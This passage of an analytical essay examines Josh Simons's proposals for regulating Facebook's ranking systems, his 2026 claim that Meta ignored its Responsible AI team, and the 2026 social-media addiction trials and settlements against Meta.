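The writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2018), who was not replying to Simons, argues in *Big Tech* that a monopolist would prefer no regulation at all, but its second choice would be regulation so demanding that no competitor could comply. He writes that Google and Facebook could afford the hundreds of millions needed to comply with EU copyright rules, but the companies that might one day replace them could not.

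The figures support his argument. Simons and Ghosh put Facebook's annual revenue at $55.8 billion, so a compliance bill of $200 million would take less than 0.5% of that. The same bill would bankrupt a rival with revenue of $50 million.

Simons has a partial defence. The utility duties would apply only to companies classed as utilities, so a small rival would not have to run citizen juries. But Simons and Ghosh define a utility by its importance to public life and give no threshold, so a growing company could not easily tell when the duties would begin. The AI Equality Act is more exposed to Doctorow's objection, since it would cover every institution that uses predictive tools. The burden on small firms would depend largely on what counted as "reasonable efforts".

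Doctorow also worries about who the regulators would be. In an interview on Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's website, he predicted that they would come from the companies, because in an industry of five firms only the executives understand the business well enough to regulate it. He expected the firms to make some concessions to the public in return for rules that protected them from challengers. Simons and Ghosh's careers illustrate the difficulty, since both knew how Facebook operated partly from doing paid work for it.

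Juries might make capture harder, since a company cannot offer jobs to a panel of citizens that changes every few months. But jurors would need somebody to explain the ranking system, and much of the information would come from Facebook. Regulators would also help choose the topics for the mini-publics, so a government that wanted to bury its critics' posts could start by steering discussion towards the kinds of speech it disliked. Simons's preference for citizens over state-appointed regulators reduces this risk, but somebody still has to convene the citizens and enforce what they decide.

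### The First Amendment

American law creates a further problem because the First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not protect users from Facebook. Simons and Ghosh argue that Facebook and Google control public infrastructure, and they quote *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court called social media "a modern public square." But the Court was describing social media in general, and it used the description to limit government power, striking down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off these sites.

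Their comparison with radio has a similar weakness. The Radio Act of 1927 licensed broadcasters on condition that they served the public interest, and the courts accepted this largely because frequencies were scarce. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court declined to extend that reasoning to the internet.

The most relevant decision, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), came after Simons's book. The Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms could remove or demote posts, and sent both cases back to the lower courts. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content rules, and that a state cannot interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. The majority left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Facebook's feed combines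 the two, predicting clicks and demoting posts that probably break the company's rules.

The decision threatens some of Simons's remedies more than others. Merger review has little to do with speech, and courts have generally given governments more room to make businesses disclose facts than to control what they publish. A jury that could overrule Facebook on political speech, backed by a federal regulator, is much more vulnerable. If the courts struck down only the juries, Facebook would still have to publish an account of its ranking system and keep its advertising staff away from that system, but it could continue to set the weights on its own.

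## What he said from 2024 to 2026 about warnings that Facebook ignored

Three months after he entered Parliament, Simons criticised X rather than Facebook. He told the Guardian that its owner, Elon Musk, was manipulating X's algorithm to boost his own political and personal interests (Stacey, *Politicians hooked on X, warns MP*, 2024). He also thought the British political class was dangerously addicted to the platform. He still had an active profile but said he was keen not to overuse it. Misinformation had spread rapidly on X during that summer's riots, and other Labour MPs were increasingly worried about it too.

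Simons had worked at Facebook, so he had no special knowledge of what Musk was doing to X. But the complaint fits his older argument about unilateral control, because an owner who can change a ranking system on his own can change it to suit himself.

Simons drew on his own experience in a Commons debate on 21 January 2025 about the Southport attack, which had preceded the riots. He said he had worked in a technology company "for a long time", and that such companies know what is circulating and what is going viral (Parallel Parliament, *Southport Attack Debate*, 2025). He asked whether ministers had the information they needed to make decisions in real time. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, replied that nobody would want ministers deciding individual cases, and that they needed the right legal framework instead. Simons did not say in that exchange that Facebook had ignored its own staff.

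### The Newscast interview

He made that accusation in March 2026, in an interview on the BBC podcast Newscast. A Los Angeles jury had just found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's childhood addiction to social media. Simons had resigned as a minister a month earlier.

He said he had quit because the company was not following his team's recommendations, City AM reported. "Every time a decision was made, it seemed like the opposite" of what was needed to deal with addictive harms, he told the BBC. He could only conclude that "they weren't serious", and he believed many others on the team had concluded the same. He thought the company's leaders didn't want to take responsibility for the harms because they cared more about engagement and revenue.

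Simons was well placed to know whether Facebook followed his team's advice, but less well placed to know its reasons. He presented the motive as an inference, calling it "the only real conclusion that I could come to". Executives might have ignored a recommendation because they wanted to protect revenue, but they might also have doubted the evidence or thought the proposed fix wouldn't work. City AM's report doesn't describe any particular recommendation, name anyone who rejected one, or give the number the company accepted. "Every time" is probably an exaggeration, since Instagram's integrity teams did use the fairness toolkit.

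It is also unclear what the team recommended about addiction. Its published work was about fairness, and Hao's 2021 investigation found that bias was the team's top priority. Members could still have raised addiction internally, and Simons's account implies they did. City AM asked Meta for comment but printed no reply.

### From engagement to addiction

Simons told Newscast that building AI systems to maximise clicks, likes, shares and angry faces amounts to "designing AI to addict people". This can happen without anyone at the company wanting addicted users, because a click is recorded the same way whether the person was glad of it or regretted it. If compulsive users click more, a system built to maximise clicks will favour whatever keeps them compulsive.

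Suppose a teenager opens Instagram ten times a day, and is glad she made six visits but regrets the other four. The company tests a reminder to take a break. The reminder prevents three visits she would have regretted and one she would have been glad she made.

| | Visits she is glad of | Visits she regrets | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| With the reminder | 5 | 1 | 6 |

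She may well think this is a good trade. But a company that judges the test by total visits will see a 40 per cent fall and drop the reminder. It would need another measure, such as asking her, to find out that she didn't want most of the lost visits.

"Addict" is a strong word for this, because people also click on things they enjoy or need, and a company can pursue engagement while limiting the worst effects. The mechanism explains why an engagement target pushes towards compulsive use, but not how many people become compulsive users or how badly it harms them. Answering those questions requires evidence about users, and much of the argument in the 2026 trials was about that evidence.

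### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, or Kaley. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. Hers was a bellwether case, a test case that helps both sides judge how juries might respond to thousands of similar claims.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared the companies to tobacco firms that knew their product did harm and denied it in public. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports that jurors saw an internal message in which an Instagram employee described the company's staff as "basically pushers". Meta replied that KGM had faced serious difficulties before she used social media.

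On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported. Meta's share was $4.2 million, or about eleven minutes of revenue at its 2025 rate. Simons said he hoped the verdict would terrify social media executives, but they had far more reason to worry about the thousands of similar cases than about the award.

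Meta first said it disagreed with the verdict and was evaluating its legal options, according to The Public's Radio's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million*. Meta and Google soon said they planned to appeal. The following month, Clarke's *Social media companies deny platforms inherently addictive*, from a British radio station, reported that Meta was appealing.

City AM reports that Simons testified in the case, and the BBC's episode description, *Why Josh Simons Resigned From Government* (2026), states that he "gave evidence at" the trial. Neither makes clear whether he spoke in the courtroom or gave a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial and can sometimes use during it. They also don't report what he told the court, so the verdict can't confirm his account of the Responsible AI team.

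### What other insiders told the juries

Other former employees gave more specific evidence at a trial of claims by state governments against Meta, which began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Twenty-nine states had sued the company in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm.

George Volichenko, a data scientist, gave an example of the kind of decision Simons complained about. He worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2018 and returned to Meta in 2022 to work on Instagram tools that discourage teenagers from overusing the app. One of these, Take a Break, was a reminder that users had to turn on themselves, and about two teenagers in a thousand used it. Volichenko told the jury that Meta rejected a proposal to turn it on by default because of the effect on core metrics, as Stanciuc reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept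 it opt-in* (2026).

If only two teenagers in a thousand turn on a reminder, it can do almost nothing for the other 998. Switching it on by default would reach nearly all of them, but it could also noticeably reduce the time they spend on the app. By leaving it off by default, Meta could truthfully tell parents that it offered the tool while keeping the tool's effect small.

Volichenko quit in 2023 after concluding that his team existed partly to protect Meta from litigation, according to MLex (2026), a legal news service. Simons also left because he had lost faith in his team's purpose. They worked on different teams, and Volichenko started his second job at about the time Simons was leaving. Volichenko's evidence supports a wider pattern, but not any particular claim about the Responsible AI team.

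Arturo Béjar, a former engineer, testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, as Ruwitch reported in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He also described a "don't ask, don't tell" policy that he said was profitable in the long run because the youngest children are its source of future users, according to The Nightly's *Meta addiction lawsuit* (2026). By then he had been a key witness against Meta in three trials. In one of them, in New Mexico, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in March. The total later rose to $942 million, and the company was also ordered to change its platforms in the state.

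MLex reported that the Oakland jury also saw a 2023 internal chat in which Instagram employees objected that company lawyers were redacting critical facts about teenagers' safety from material going to senior executives, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. At a trial in New Mexico, another former employee testified that Meta had suppressed internal safety research after the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed what the company knew about harm to young people (Yuan, 2026, *Meta whistleblower testifies in New Mexico trial over online harms to children*).

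This evidence slightly complicates Simons's explanation. He describes leaders who put revenue first, which suggests that they understood the warnings and chose to ignore them. If lawyers were removing the most alarming facts, some leaders may have made decisions without seeing the full warnings. That would hardly excuse the company, since the lawyers worked for it, but it would be a different problem and need a different remedy. The complaints date from after Simons left, and he hasn't said whether anything similar happened to his team's advice.

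A witness named Wynter gave evidence that helped both sides. In 2023 he had complained to a colleague about Meta's public reply to the states, which cited more than 30 tools for safety and family support. He called those tools a "mismatch" with the states' allegations and wrote that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement". But MLex reported that he also told the jury he believed in Meta's efforts to reduce harmful content, and that the company had made surprising and significant progress in 2024.

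### Meta's defence

Meta's main answer to the charge of addiction was that heavy use differs from addiction. Mosseri, testifying in Los Angeles in February 2026, distinguished clinical addiction from what he called "problematic use". PBS News' *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted* reported that the plaintiff's lawyer then confronted him with what he had said on a podcast a few years earlier.

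A doctor can reasonably distinguish overuse from addiction. A diagnosis requires more than showing that someone uses an app too much, and Simons has not offered enough evidence for one. But the distinction does less to answer his complaint about design. The teenager in the example regrets four visits a day, and the company would be wrong to ignore them even if no doctor would call her an addict.

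Facebook researchers had proposed studying whether certain features could contribute to addiction or "addictive"-like behaviour, according to documents described in Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. The proposal doesn't establish that the features were addictive, but it suggests that the researchers thought the question worth asking. Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies* reported that a former Facebook safety executive testified in a separate trial in Tennessee that Meta's definition of problematic use was deficient and lacked data.

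Mosseri took the stand again in Oakland on 25 August and defended Meta's record on child safety, privacy and openness with users. The next day, the states announced a settlement. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The deal ended the trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify or the jury could reach a verdict.

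The payment equals about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Losing could have cost far more, since the company faced a possible penalty of $200 billion, according to AFP's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026). Meta might have settled to avoid that risk even if it expected to win, so the payment is weak evidence that the accusations were true.

The terms are better evidence of what outside pressure can achieve. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, with enforced pauses, and to stop sending them push notifications during school hours. It also agreed to check ages more reliably and to limit features such as "like" counts. The pauses resemble the default reminder that Volichenko said Meta had turned down, so 47 states with a trial under way got something close to what his colleagues couldn't get through the company's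 own process.

### Meta's internal review since he left

The Information reported that Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. The company said it would continue to invest in responsible AI. Spreading specialists among product teams can bring them closer to decisions, but it leaves fewer people whose main job is to question those decisions.

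A larger change followed. Meta's product teams had to put new features and changes to algorithms through a review of risks such as breaches of privacy and harm to children before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new and complex ones. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people.

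Automated review could be more consistent than a tired or rushed reviewer. But it depends on the product team describing its feature accurately, and on someone having already thought of the relevant risk. A human reviewer can ask an awkward question that isn't on the form. She may not get her way, as Simons says his team did not, but her objection at least makes someone aware of the disagreement.

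Meta then cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some in its integrity teams, and reports in June described a plan for AI to take over 90 per cent of content moderation, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. This is separate from the 90 per cent plan for risk assessment, which examines a product before its launch. Moderation deals with what people post on it afterwards. APC, which campaigns on internet rights, warned that weakening integrity teams would do the most damage in countries where online abuse can turn into violence.

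In Burne's *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (2026), a former Meta trainer argued that human reviewers remain essential. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook executive, describes how the company's integrity teams were dismantled in a memoir published in October 2026, which she discussed in Hendrix's *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy* (2026). Meta presents the use of AI as an investment in safety. After a hearing on 24 March 2026, it told British MPs in writing that safety was "a top priority" and cited its more advanced technology for enforcing content rules.

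### The policies he backed

In the Newscast interview, Simons backed banning under-16s from social media and keeping phones out of schools, City AM reported. He also said politicians should not be let "off the hook" for improving regulation. The British government was already consulting on a ban for under-16s.

He had said more about regulation in a Commons speech on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had its second reading on 12 February 2025 (Hansard, 2025). He spent most of the speech arguing that Britain had become too afraid of risk. He wanted the health service to make much more use of anonymised patient data, and asked "whose interests does the privacy lobby serve?" Social media was his "rare exception", where he thought the country should worry more (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*). He said that platforms gather data about "our unthinking scrolling"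 to build algorithms that bring in advertising money, and that they contribute little to growth or human welfare.

He supported two measures in the bill that affect platforms. One would create a market in digital verification services, which he considered vital for checking ages and so for protecting children. The other would let researchers obtain online safety data held by technology companies, and he hoped the government would take it further. The plan he and Ghosh published in 2020 also included researcher access, but he didn't mention its citizen juries or internal firewalls in the speech.

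A ban for under-16s is easier to explain to voters than a citizen jury, and it could protect children without waiting for Meta to redesign anything. But it would do little for 17-year-olds or adults, whose feeds would still depend on weights that Meta alone sets. It also needs reliable age checks, so adults would have to prove their age too. Simons seems less troubled by that than many privacy campaigners would be.

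He had limited opportunity to pursue these ideas in Parliament. He sat on the Commons science and technology committee for only seven weeks, from 21 October to 9 December 2024, and left long before it questioned Meta in March 2026. As a minister, he spoke mostly about the government's digital identity scheme. The website Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary records, lists his Commons contributions from April 2025 to February 2026, and none is about social media platforms.

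By June 2026, newspapers were reporting government plans to ban teenagers from harmful social media, and the Liberal Democrats were pressing for age ratings like those for films, according to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety*. Simons had left the Commons in May. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on those plans, or on the Oakland settlement in August.
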